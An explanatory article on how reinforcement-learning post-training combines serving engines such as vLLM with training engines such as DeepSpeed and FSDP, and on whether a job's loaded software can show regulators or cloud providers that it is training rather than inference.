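# Whether software still shows if an AI job is training or inference, now that reinforcement learning combines both

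## Training, inference and the software each one loads

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. Training changes the weights, while inference runs the model to get outputs without changing them. Both run on graphics processors (GPUs), often in the same data centres, but for years developers used one set of programs to train models and another to answer users. The libraries, or packages of reusable code, that a computing job loaded therefore gave some indication of which kind of work it was doing.

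Reinforcement learning (RL) has blurred the distinction between training and inference. In RL post-training, developers now improve a model after its main training by having it write answers, scoring them, and adjusting the weights according to the scores. Writing the answers is inference, and developers use inference software for it, but they produce the answers only to change the weights. "Training" can therefore mean only the computation that changes weights, or it can also include any computation done to produce outputs for that purpose. Under a rule that uses the narrower meaning, a large part of modern model development would not count as training.

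### What a training step does

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference needs only forward passes, in which tokens go through the model's layers in order. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

In ordinary pre-training, the software also compares the model's probabilities with the text that actually came next and computes the loss, a number that is large when the predictions were poor. A backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to compute the gradients, which are derivatives that measure how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, the optimizer step uses the gradients to change the weights. Adam, a very common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its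 recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each change.

A GPU that trains a model has to hold the weights, the gradients, the optimizer state (for Adam, the running averages) and the activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. *MegaTrain* (2026) counts two bytes per weight for the weights, two for the gradients and eight for Adam's averages. At twelve bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 840 GB before any activations, while an H100, a standard data-centre GPU, has 80 GB. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) counts eighteen bytes, because it includes a second, more precise copy of the weights and higher-precision gradients. On that count, even a model with 8 billion weights needs 144 GB. On either count, the weights in their working form are a small part of the total. Activations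 take no fixed number of bytes per weight, since they grow with the length of the texts and the number in a batch. With large batches they can take up nearly all the memory, according to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026).

According to the same primer, gradients and optimizer state depend on how many weights are being trained, not how many the model has. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, shrinks both by freezing the main weights and training a small added set, the adapter. If the adapter is one-hundredth the size of the 70-billion-weight model, the gradients and Adam averages shrink from 700 GB to 7 GB on *MegaTrain*'s count. The job still needs 140 GB for the frozen weights, plus memory for activations, but it uses very little of the memory that most clearly marks a training job.

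### Prefill and decode

Inference keeps no gradients or optimizer state, and it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. It does keep the weights and the key-value cache. An operation called attention relates each new token to all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. The software stores these lists in the cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

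Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of the cache for one request as

2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel units of attention), D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens so far and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values each need their own storage. For a 70-billion-weight model of the Llama type, with 80 layers, 8 heads, a length of 128 and two bytes per number, this comes to 320 KiB per token. One request with 128,000 tokens of context takes about 40 GiB. A hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens approach a full tebibyte, several times the size of the model. Memory in inference thus rises and falls with the traffic, whereas most of what a training job holds stays the same size from one step to the next.

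A request goes through two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, reading the entire cache at each step and adding one entry to it. The phases strain different parts of the chip. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains this with the roofline model, in which the achievable speed is either the chip's peak arithmetic rate or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of calculations it does per byte fetched, whichever is lower. Prefill does many calculations per byte, so it is limited by arithmetic, while decode does few and is limited by memory bandwidth. When decoding a single request, the chip has to fetch the weight matrices again for each token, which leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. Li and colleagues estimate that a request with a 128,000-token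 prompt and a 32,000-token answer reads about 1.5 petabytes from the cache alone.

### What each engine does well

A training engine is software that computes gradients and updates weights. The main examples are Megatron, DeepSpeed, FSDP and TorchTitan. No single GPU can hold the training state of a large model, so much of the engine's work is dividing the training across GPUs. It can give each GPU a different slice of the data, a different group of layers or a part of every matrix, and it can also split up the gradients and optimizer state. The engine also has to synchronize the GPUs, because an update needs gradients from all of them.

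A serving engine is software that generates outputs quickly for many requests. It too can divide a model among GPUs, but as Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *HybridFlow*, it has only the weights and the key-value cache to divide. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the length of each answer isn't known in advance. Many older systems reserved a continuous stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might need, and much of that space went unused. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, introduced PagedAttention, which splits the cache into small blocks and allocates them as an answer grows. vLLM also uses continuous batching, which updates the set of active requests after every decode step, so a new request can start when a short answer finishes instead of waiting for the rest of the batch. SGLang, another such engine, also indexes stored keys and values by the text that produced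 them, so a new request that opens with the same words can reuse them.

Both types of engine do their arithmetic with kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Sheng and colleagues divide a round of RL post-training into three stages: generate, score and update. The small example below shows each stage, using the arithmetic of GRPO, a common method that Verma (2026) describes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*.

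Suppose the prompt is a maths problem with a known solution. In the first stage, the current model writes a group of eight answers, called rollouts. They differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This stage is ordinary prefill and decode, and a serving engine suits it well because all eight answers can share the prompt's cached keys and values. The engine also records the probability of each token it picks.

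In the second stage a program checks the results. Say two answers are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation.

The right answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

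The third stage is the only one with a backward pass. A training engine first runs the model forward once over the eight finished answers, which is far faster than generating them because every token is already there. For each token, it divides the model's present probability by the recorded one and multiplies the ratio by the answer's advantage. It stops rewarding changes that push the ratio beyond a narrow band, typically about 20 per cent either way, to keep any single batch from changing the model too much. The backward pass and optimizer step then make tokens from the two right answers more likely and tokens from the six wrong ones less likely. The new weights must be copied to the serving engine before the next round, a step known as weight synchronisation. If it fails, the engine keeps generating answers from an outdated model.

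Other methods need more models. PPO, the version that Sheng and colleagues take as standard, uses four: the model being trained, a critic that estimates how well an answer will score, a reward model that scores it, and a frozen reference copy used to measure how far the trained model has drifted. The reward and reference models only run forward passes, and the GPU stores only their weights between uses. A single RL run can therefore include models that are not being trained, on GPUs that never compute a gradient.

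Only the third stage is training in the narrow sense, but all three are in the wide sense, and the first can take the most time. Verma reports that generation took up most of the time in each round. Those runs used one or a few GPUs, and the share will vary with the model and the length of its answers. But generation is slow in other runs too, because it decodes one token at a time and the other stages do not.

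### Jobs, processes and pipelines

A process, not a job, loads libraries, so questions about what "a job" loads are easy to get wrong. A process is one running program with its own memory. A job is a piece of work that someone submits to a cluster's scheduler, which assigns machines to it. A pipeline is a series of steps towards one result, and it may sit inside one job or span many.

A single job can start many processes. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) collected data from twelve volunteers on LUMI, a European supercomputer. Their 13,448 jobs started 2,317,859 processes, about 172 per job, and a great many of these only created or deleted files. An RL pipeline has fewer trivial parts but the same structure. Its training engine and serving engine may be processes in one job, or two jobs that the scheduler treats as unrelated. Anyone asking what the software shows must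 therefore first decide whether they mean a process, a job or the whole pipeline.

### Five levels of software evidence

Evidence about software also comes at different depths, from a word on a form to a log of what the GPU did.

| Evidence | What it can record | What it cannot record |
|---|---|---|
| Declared category | The operator's account of what the job is for | Whether the account is true |
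| Installed packages | The software available on the machine or in the job's environment | Whether any process ever opened it |
| Loaded libraries | The software a particular process brought into memory | Whether the process used it, and for what |
| Functions called | Which routines ran, for instance one that starts a backward pass | Why they ran, or what became of the output |
| Kernels run | The operations the GPU carried out | The purpose of the work; many operations occur in training and inference alike |

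Software security already distinguishes the second level from the third. A software bill of materials is an inventory of components. *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates a "Deployed" inventory of what is present on a system from a "Runtime" inventory of what a running system loads or executes. CISA warns that a Deployed inventory may not reflect what actually runs. A Runtime inventory requires observing the system while it runs, and some details may appear only after it has run for a while.

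SIREN, one tool that records loaded libraries, inserts a small piece of code into each new process to report what that process has loaded. Jakobsche and colleagues built it because the evidence that was easier to collect was unreliable. Users can name a job anything, and the lists of software modules that clusters keep include modules that load by default or that someone copied in with an old script. Most AI work is written in Python, and a Python program appears only under the name of the Python interpreter, so SIREN checks which package files the interpreter has mapped into memory. It still misses programs with all their libraries built in, and as first deployed it missed processes inside containers, the sealed software bundles in which many AI jobs run.

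Loading a library also doesn't prove that a process used it. On LUMI, 54 processes running the ordinary command shell had loaded a mathematics library that the shell does not typically need. Jakobsche and colleagues could only suggest that the cause was most likely a script that used a command-line calculator, or possibly another library or module. A fourth-level record would show whether the shell ever called the mathematics library. *Library function tracking with XALT* (2016) describes an extension to the older tool XALT that makes such records by tracking the external functions an application calls. GPU profilers produce kernel logs, which are more detailed still.

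Looking at deeper levels of the software doesn't always show whether a job is training, however. Training in the wide sense is defined by its purpose, and the declaration is the only one of the five levels that states a purpose. A serving engine that generates eight answers to a maths problem may call the same functions and run the same kernels whether the answers go to a student or to a training engine.

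### Why a rule-maker would look at software

Rules on advanced AI have mostly applied to training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), this is because a model's capability came, for a time, from training compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and puts extra duties on its developer. Applying such a threshold requires knowing which computation was training, and at present the developer is the one who knows. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on companies' own figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

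*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that the companies that rent out computing power do some of the checking. A provider would ask a large customer what a job is for, classify the job by its observable traits, and follow up if the classification didn't match the customer's answer. The paper suggests mostly physical traits, such as how many chips the job uses, how busy they are and how they communicate. Cloud services are normally designed so that providers cannot inspect a customer's code or data. Automatic classifiers have done well using such physical traits, and one told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But these results come mostly from jobs that researchers ran themselves, and the paper acknowledges that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

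A list of the software a job loads looks attractive as evidence because it is more specific than a power reading and reveals much less than source code. Supercomputing centres already gather such lists for their own planning. NERSC, a US government computing centre, monitors the Python packages its users import, and counted more than a thousand PyTorch users between May and November 2024. Papka, Vishwanath and Simini matched library records with scheduler data from Argonne National Laboratory's Polaris machine to see which research fields used which libraries (*Evaluating the Usage of Python Libraries on a Production Supercomputer*, 2025). PyTorch can both train and run models, so its presence indicates machine learning but not whether the job is training or inference.

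Specialised software used to be a reasonable sign of whether a job was training or inference, because developers used different products for each. NVIDIA, for example, describes its TensorRT library as focused on running networks that are already trained, and as a complement to training frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. RL post-training uses both kinds of software together, so the software no longer identifies the job as one or the other. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement in current RL frameworks, in which vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts and FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients.

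## Serving engines inside reinforcement-learning training jobs

An RL job could in principle generate text without a serving engine, since the training engine already holds the model and runs the forward passes that generation requires. But memory bandwidth limits decoding, so generation is slow unless the software is built for it. *DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 256-token prompt and a 256-token answer. Generating the answer takes 256 passes through the model, while training on the finished text takes only a few. Generation accounted for about a fifth of the arithmetic in this example, but it could take a large part of the time.

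A reinforcement-learning framework, the software that joins training and generation into one loop, can spend most of its time on generation if it handles that step badly. NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner generated answers without a key-value cache, and Sheng and colleagues found that generation took up to 81.2 per cent of each round.

The two stages also work best with the model split across GPUs in different ways. To train a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs, developers often split it into eight parts, one per GPU, to share the arithmetic. For generation, it can be better to split the model into only two parts and keep four complete copies, each handling a quarter of the prompts. With fewer parts, each GPU does larger multiplications and exchanges fewer partial results for every token. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 16 GPUs with training split eight ways. Using two parts instead of eight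 for generation reduced generation time by 60.3 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model, and using four parts reduced it by 36.4 per cent for a 13-billion-weight one. Splitting the models even less brought no further gain, because each GPU then had to hold more of the key-value cache.

An RL job needs both training software and fast generation software, and it needs the same weights in two layouts. DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and HybridFlow, which appeared in 2023 and 2024, each meet these needs in a different way.

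### DeepSpeed-Chat: one engine with two modes

Microsoft's DeepSpeed team released DeepSpeed-Chat in 2023. Its central part, the Hybrid Engine, switches one model between training and inference modes.

In training mode, the Hybrid Engine uses ZeRO, DeepSpeed's memory-saving method, which divides the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs. When a GPU reaches a layer, it has to fetch the weights it lacks from the others. That is tolerable in training, where one fetch serves thousands of tokens, but in decoding each fetch would serve only one token of each answer. The Hybrid Engine therefore switches to tensor parallelism for generation, in which each GPU keeps a fixed slice of every matrix and the GPUs exchange only intermediate results. It also switches to inference kernels and makes room for a key-value cache. When the answers are complete, it returns to the training layout.

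Yao and colleagues report that the inference kernels made generation up to 9 times faster than with Hugging Face's software and up to 15 times faster than with Colossal-AI, two alternatives at the time. The RL stage for a 13-billion-weight model took nine hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost about $290.

Both modes belonged to the DeepSpeed package, so a list of the libraries in such a job would have shown a well-known training engine and no separate serving engine, even though the job might spend much of its time generating. RL jobs therefore combined training and inference before they began to include separate serving engines.

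### OpenRLHF: a second copy of the weights

A single team had to write and maintain both halves of the Hybrid Engine, and its fast generation worked for only a limited range of model designs. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) left generation to vLLM, which other developers were already improving for ordinary serving. OpenRLHF uses DeepSpeed for training, while Ray, a system for running programs across many machines, starts the processes and assigns GPUs to them.

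In this design, vLLM has its own GPUs and its own copy of the weights. For a 7-billion-weight model on 16 GPUs, Hu and colleagues gave four GPUs to the model being trained, four to the critic, two each to the reference and reward models, and four to vLLM. Each vLLM GPU held a complete copy of the model. After every update, the training processes sent the new weights to vLLM through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs.

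Hu and colleagues timed the stages of PPO for 1,024 prompts in OpenRLHF and in a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned and partly fixed. They used 16 A800 GPUs for the smaller model and 32 for the larger. Times are in seconds.

| Model and framework | Generating | Moving weights | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, DeepSpeed-Chat | 590 | 66 | 74 | 126 | 855 |
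| 7 billion, OpenRLHF | 263 | 4 | 33 | 171 | 471 |
| 70 billion, DeepSpeed-Chat | 3,473 | 1,158 | 2,013 | 3,763 | 10,407 |
| 70 billion, OpenRLHF | 2,253 | 112 | 323 | 1,801 | 4,489 |

The OpenRLHF developers made these measurements of a competitor themselves, but the difference in generation speed is large. With the smaller model, vLLM on four GPUs generated the answers more than twice as fast as DeepSpeed-Chat on all sixteen. This speedup is a strong practical reason to put a serving engine inside a training job.

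The drawback is that vLLM's GPUs and the training GPUs each sit idle while the other group works. The weights also have to be moved between them every round, which means 140 GB for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Sheng and colleagues say that moving them can take up to 36.4 per cent of the round when training and generation use different GPUs. In the OpenRLHF timings above, the figure is only 2.5 per cent, so it evidently depends heavily on the network and the software.

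### HybridFlow: one copy in two layouts

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance released HybridFlow in 2024 as an open-source framework called veRL. It generates with vLLM, as OpenRLHF does, and can train and generate on the same GPUs, as DeepSpeed-Chat can, so it doesn't need a second set of GPUs for another copy of the model. Between the two stages it reshards the model, which means it changes how it splits the weights across GPUs from the training layout to the generation layout.

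The 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs shows how this works. At two bytes per weight the model takes up 14 GB.

1. When a training step ends, each GPU holds one-eighth of the model, or 1.75 GB. Call these parts 1 to 8, after the GPUs that hold them.
2. GPUs 1 to 4 send one another their parts, so that each ends up with parts 1 to 4, which make up half the model. GPUs 5 to 8 do the same with the other half. Every GPU has now received three parts, or 5.25 GB, and holds 7 GB.
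3. GPU 1 pairs up with GPU 5, GPU 2 with GPU 6, and so on. Each pair holds one complete model, so there are four copies.
4. Each pair generates answers to a quarter of the prompts. In a batch of 1,024 prompts, that is 256 per pair.
5. The GPUs exchange the finished answers and return to the training layout, with one-eighth of the model each. The other models score the answers, and the backward pass and optimizer step follow.

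HybridFlow pairs the GPUs in step 3 so that every GPU's training part is also a part that it needs for generation. If neighbours were paired instead (GPU 1 with GPU 2 and GPU 3 with GPU 4), GPU 2 would have to generate with the second half of the model, while its training part belongs to the first half. GPU 2 and three of the other GPUs would then need extra memory to keep their training parts for the next training step.

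The pairing saves communication too. If M is the size of the model, t the number of parts in training and g the number in generation, each GPU receives

M × (1/g − 1/t),

which here is 14 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 5.25 GB. With neighbouring pairs, each GPU first collects the whole model and then discards what it does not need. It receives M × (1 − 1/t), or 12.25 GB, and for a moment has to hold all 14 GB.

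### What HybridFlow gained

Sheng and colleagues compared HybridFlow with DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and NeMo-Aligner on up to 128 A100 GPUs, using Llama models of 7 to 70 billion weights and three RL methods. HybridFlow processed 1.53 to 20.57 times as many tokens per second as the other systems.

The ends of that range come from very different comparisons. The 1.53 figure comes from running a 7-billion-weight model on all 128 GPUs, compared with OpenRLHF, the best of the other systems in that test. The 20.57 figure is against NeMo-Aligner, an older system whose lack of a key-value cache, a standard technique, explains much of the gap. The averages for PPO are more informative: 3.25 times the speed of OpenRLHF, 3.67 times that of DeepSpeed-Chat and 12.52 times that of NeMo-Aligner. Part of the gain comes from resharding, which cut the time to switch between training and generation by 55.2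 per cent on average, and by as much as 89.1 per cent for 70-billion-weight models.

Sheng and colleagues fixed every answer in these tests at exactly 1,024 tokens to be fair to systems without continuous batching. In real runs some answers are many times longer than others, and the tests don't show how the frameworks would compare then.

The paper also reports that training the main model and generating answers with it together took 58.9 per cent of the time in HybridFlow. The rest includes work with PPO's other models, such as scoring the answers and updating the critic.

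When the models were equal in size, HybridFlow ran fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs if all the models shared the same GPUs. On 96 or 128 GPUs, separating them was sometimes faster. For 13-billion-weight models on 128 GPUs, the fastest arrangement used 64 GPUs for the model being trained, 32 for the critic and 16 each for the reference and reward models.

### Taking turns on the same GPUs

A colocated RL job alternates between training and generation on the same GPUs, while a disaggregated job uses separate GPUs for each. Colocation avoids much of the idle time, but the training and serving engines each need most of the GPU's memory, so one has to release it while the other runs.

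vLLM does this with a feature called sleep mode, which releases most of the GPU memory without stopping the program. vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation describes two levels. At level 1, vLLM moves the weights to the computer's main memory and discards the key-value cache. At level 2 it discards the weights as well, keeping only some smaller data that it set up when it loaded the model. Level 2 suits RL because the old weights are about to be out of date anyway. In the documentation's example, a DeepSeek model split across four GPUs, level 2 frees 80 GiB on each GPU and needs only 2.35 GiB of main memory per GPU to do it.

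In a colocated job that uses vLLM and DeepSpeed, a round goes as follows:

1. vLLM generates the answers. DeepSpeed is asleep too, with most of its data off the GPU.
2. vLLM goes to sleep and frees its memory.
3. DeepSpeed loads its data back onto the GPU and runs the forward pass, backward pass and optimizer step.
4. vLLM wakes up partially. It reserves memory for the weights but not yet for the cache, and the training engine copies in the new weights.
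5. DeepSpeed frees its memory, vLLM reserves space for an empty cache, and the next round begins.

vLLM wakes in two stages to avoid running out of memory. During the copying, the GPU may have to hold weights for both engines, and a large cache on top of that might not fit.

The vLLM process stays alive throughout, so its libraries stay loaded. An inspector who listed the job's libraries during the backward pass would find vLLM even though it was idle, and one who listed them during generation would find the training engine. An inspector can therefore tell from the loaded libraries that a job contains both engines, but not which one is working.

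A job that uses sleep mode isn't necessarily training, because the feature is also useful for inference. vLLM (2025) recommends it to operators who serve two models that each fit on a GPU but don't fit together, so that one can sleep while the other handles requests. In a test on an A100, a small Qwen model woke from level 1 sleep in 0.26 seconds, whereas restarting vLLM and loading the model took 37.6 seconds. Most of the time saved comes from keeping the process alive, since a new process has to set up its memory and prepare its kernels again. AIBrix, a platform for serving models, can wake a sleeping model when a request for it arrives.

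Level 2 is no better as a sign of training, because a server that switches between models can also use it and then reload the same weights from disk. In an RL job, the weights instead come from a training engine and differ after each round, but a list of libraries shows neither fact.

### How much of the time goes to generation

Based on the timings in the table above, generation took 56 per cent of OpenRLHF's total time for the 7-billion-weight model and 50 per cent for the 70-billion-weight one. But Hu and colleagues also profiled PPO with a 7-billion-weight Llama model and found that generation took about 80 per cent of the time. OpenRLHF's *Architecture Foundation* page still gives roughly that figure.

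Recent estimates for models that reason at length are similar. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, put generation at 70 to 80 per cent of the time in a typical run, citing two papers from 2025. Their own experiments, which partly check this estimate, used veRL with vLLM and FSDP, colocated on 32 H800 GPUs, and corrected for small differences between the probabilities the two engines compute. In the standard runs, the GPUs wait at the end of each round for the few longest answers. RollVerify instead pauses unfinished answers, starts training on the finished ones, and resumes the others in the next round after removing any part that no longer fits the updated model.

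With answers of up to about 32,000 tokens, this cut the GPU time needed to train an 8-billion-weight model by 41 per cent, from 98.1 GPU-days to 57.5, with almost no change in accuracy. At 64,000 tokens it saved 48 per cent. The method mainly saves time in generation, so generation probably took at least 41 and 48 per cent of the original runs, which is consistent with the 70 to 80 per cent. At 8,000 tokens the saving was only 9 per cent, because there was less waiting to eliminate.

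By these figures, many RL post-training jobs spend at least half their time on generation, which counts as training only in the wide sense.

### What the frameworks support now

OpenRLHF has changed its advice since 2024. Hu and colleagues had argued that sharing GPUs among all the models became inefficient as models grew, and presented the use of separate GPUs as OpenRLHF's advantage. OpenRLHF's *Hybrid Engine* page now recommends sharing GPUs whenever memory allows, because sleep mode lets the serving and training engines both fit. It still suggests separate GPUs for models of 70 billion weights or more. Asynchronous mode also requires separate GPUs for vLLM, which keeps generating during training and so can never sleep. The framework is still based on Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed, and its developers added a new RL method in September 2026.

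veRL gives users more choice of engines. veRL's *Installation* guide offers FSDP, Megatron-LM and VeOmni for training, and vLLM and SGLang for generation. A typical run uses one of each. veRL's release notes add TorchTitan as a training engine and TensorRT-LLM as a serving engine. TensorRT-LLM belongs to the same NVIDIA product family as the inference library TensorRT. A product sold for inference can now generate rollouts inside a training job.

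veRL's project page names ByteDance, Amazon, LinkedIn, Microsoft Research and Moonshot AI among the organisations that use the framework or contribute to it, and says that it can handle models of up to 671 billion weights on hundreds of GPUs. Combining the two kinds of engine is therefore not a laboratory curiosity. Other developers have built frameworks in the same way. PyTorch's *Introducing torchforge* (2025) presents an experimental one that joins vLLM to TorchTitan.

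A job that runs veRL isn't necessarily doing RL, because the framework also supports supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from finished examples and generates no rollouts.

### The libraries in a veRL job

A veRL user names a serving engine and a training engine in the launch command. Ray then starts every worker process with the same installed packages, so a package list doesn't distinguish a process that generates answers from one that computes gradients. The list can also include engines that the run never uses. For example, one official veRL image from 2025 contained both vLLM and SGLang.

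Lists of loaded libraries are harder to interpret because veRL has changed how it splits a job into processes. In an earlier release, the part of vLLM that runs the model was inside the training process, so a single process loaded both engines. A later release moved that part into a separate process, which receives new weights through GPU memory shared with the training process. An inspector who looks at only one process may now miss either the training or the inference.

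The training engine can also be hard to detect. Megatron-LM is a separate package with a recognisable name, but FSDP is part of PyTorch, which vLLM also needs, so finding PyTorch does not reveal whether a job is training. In a job that combines FSDP with vLLM, the best-known specialised library is a serving engine. Unless the inspector can see which parts of PyTorch the job uses, the only signs of training are the reinforcement-learning framework's name and some supporting packages.

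The table lists libraries for a veRL run that generates with vLLM. It draws on veRL's installation guide, the dependencies in Anyscale's *train llm with verl*, and the contents of the 2025 image. Some of the libraries are optional, and no single process has to load them all.

| Purpose | Libraries |
|---|---|
| Running the RL loop | veRL; Ray, which starts the processes and assigns GPUs; TensorDict, which holds the data that passes between stages; Hydra, which reads the settings |
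| Generating answers | vLLM; FlashInfer, which supplies kernels |
| Computing gradients and updating weights | FSDP, inside PyTorch, or Megatron-LM with Transformer Engine and Apex; FlashAttention, which supplies attention kernels |
| Supporting both engines | PyTorch; Hugging Face Transformers, which supplies model code; NVIDIA's CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL |
| Training with LoRA | PEFT |
| Handling data and recording results | Datasets, PyArrow, pandas, NumPy and Weights & Biases |

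## Rollout servers that run as separate jobs

A colocated RL job loads both a serving engine and a training engine, but a disaggregated run can split rollout generation and training into separate jobs, which can be in different data centres or belong to different companies. The rollout job computes no gradients and may load a serving engine but no training engine, though its only purpose is to supply rollouts to a trainer, the program that runs the training engine.

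### Why developers separate training from generation

Researchers at Peking University and the AI company StepFun first built their RL framework around shared GPUs to avoid idle time. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why they switched to separate GPUs as their training runs grew.

One reason is that extra GPUs speed up training more than generation. In tests with a 7-billion-weight model, adding GPUs soon stopped reducing generation time, because the new GPUs mostly held more copies of the model and each copy decoded no faster.

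Sharing hardware also forces training and rollouts to use the same type of chip. The H20, an NVIDIA GPU suited to inference, has more memory bandwidth than the H800 (4 TB per second against 3.35) but only 15 per cent of its arithmetic speed, and a machine full of H20s costs about 35 per cent as much. Memory bandwidth limits decoding, so the H20 is better value for rollouts and the H800 for training.

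Rollout servers can also be in a different data centre from the trainer, because they work independently and need only prompts and new weights. Training GPUs constantly exchange data with one another, which is hard to do between data centres, so a company with several medium-sized data centres can train in one and generate in the others. In StreamRL, the trainer controls the generation service with only two commands, one to send prompts and one to update the weights. Zhong and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of earlier systems, and up to 1.33 times as much work per dollar when training and generation run on different chips in different data centres.

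Developers therefore have ordinary financial reasons to generate rollouts far from the trainer, on hardware sold for inference. In such a run, both the chips and the libraries make the rollout job look like inference.

### Training on slightly old answers

Running training and generation on separate GPUs saves little if each still has to wait for the other. Asynchronous RL avoids most of the waiting by letting the servers generate with old weights while the trainer computes new ones. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version. The servers generate batch 0 with the original weights (version 0). While the trainer uses batch 0 to compute version 1, the servers generate batch 1, still with version 0. They get version 1 in time for batch 2, and from then on every batch comes from weights one version behind.

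This lag is called staleness. *BiDiRL* (Tan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the number of versions between the weights that generated an answer and the weights the trainer is updating. Some staleness seems harmless. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 1.5-billion-weight model with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose just as they did in a synchronous run. The model was small and its answers were about 2,000 tokens long, so this is weak evidence about larger runs, but developers have since used asynchronous training on much larger models.

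An asynchronous rollout server also looks more like a public chatbot service from the outside, because it is almost constantly busy. It can take a new request whenever an old one finishes, whereas a synchronous server stops generating whenever the trainer runs.

BiDiRL also makes it harder to tell training from inference by looking at the software. It lets idle training GPUs generate rollouts and idle rollout GPUs train, which made training 1.05 to 1.94 times as fast as in three other frameworks. To switch quickly, it starts workers for both roles on each group of GPUs and leaves one set passive. An inspector could therefore find a training engine on a GPU that had so far only generated text, whereas an ordinary rollout server has no training engine.

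### Changing the weights of a running server

A rollout server has to accept new weights without restarting. RL frameworks used to add their own code to vLLM for this, and most wrote nearly the same code. In May 2026 vLLM's developers built the feature into the engine, as Hao, Hegde and colleagues explain in *Native RL APIs in vLLM*. An update has four phases:

1. Initialisation opens a channel between the trainer and vLLM. This happens once, before training begins.
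2. The start command prepares vLLM's workers to receive weights.
3. The update command moves the weights, either all together or in several parts.
4. The finish command does any remaining processing, such as converting the weights to a format with fewer bits.

The last three phases repeat after every training step, or every few steps.

vLLM offers two routes for the weights. If the trainer and vLLM use separate GPUs, the trainer broadcasts the weights through NCCL. If they share a GPU, they use CUDA IPC (inter-process communication), in which the trainer passes vLLM a reference to the memory that holds the weights. Neither route requires an unusual library. NCCL, for instance, also carries data between GPUs when an ordinary server splits a model among them.

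With the built-in interface, a rollout server no longer needs a framework's own code to receive weights, so it can be a standard copy of vLLM. This removes one possible clue that the server is part of a training job. The remaining signs are in its settings. In Hao and colleagues' example, the operator chooses a transfer route when starting vLLM, and control through the web interface requires a developer mode. A list of loaded libraries would show neither setting.

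Before an update, the trainer pauses generation. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* documentation gives three ways to do it:

| Mode | Requests already running | New requests during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | vLLM stops them and returns what they have produced | vLLM rejects them |
| Wait | vLLM finishes them before it pauses | vLLM rejects them |
| Keep | vLLM freezes them and continues them afterwards | vLLM accepts them and puts them in a queue |

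"Abort" and "keep" both suit asynchronous RL, though the client has to resend the request after an abort. "Wait" does not suit it, because a single long answer would delay the new weights for every server.

Pausing is harder when a model runs on many GPUs that have to work together. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some parts of the network, called experts, and all the GPUs that hold the experts have to join each forward pass. Earlier versions of vLLM could freeze if one GPU had begun a pass while another was paused, waiting for new weights. Now each engine first stops scheduling its own work but still joins any pass that another engine needs. Every 32 steps, the GPUs check whether all the engines have reached this state, and if so, they stop together.

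### One request across a weight update

*RLHF Async New APIs*, an example script in vLLM's documentation, shows what happens to a request. The script uses two GPUs. The first runs Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that has had only its main training, in vLLM. The second holds Qwen3-1.7B, its finished version. The script sends vLLM thirteen prompts, including "The capital of France is", and allows up to 110 tokens for each answer.

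1. vLLM processes the prompt and begins to answer with the base model's weights.
2. Once any of the thirteen answers reaches ten tokens, the script pauses vLLM in keep mode. The unfinished answer stays in the queue.
3. The second GPU broadcasts the finished model's weights, and vLLM writes them over the old ones.
4. vLLM resumes and writes the rest of the answer with the new weights.

The client receives one answer with a pause in the middle, although two different models generated it. The same happens in real RL runs, but the two sets of weights are usually almost identical.

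The operator also has to decide whether to keep the key-value cache, because the old weights produced it. If vLLM clears the cache, it recomputes the keys and values for the prompt and the first part of the answer, and the new weights produce everything after the pause. Keeping the cache saves that work, but the new weights then rely partly on keys and values computed by the old weights.

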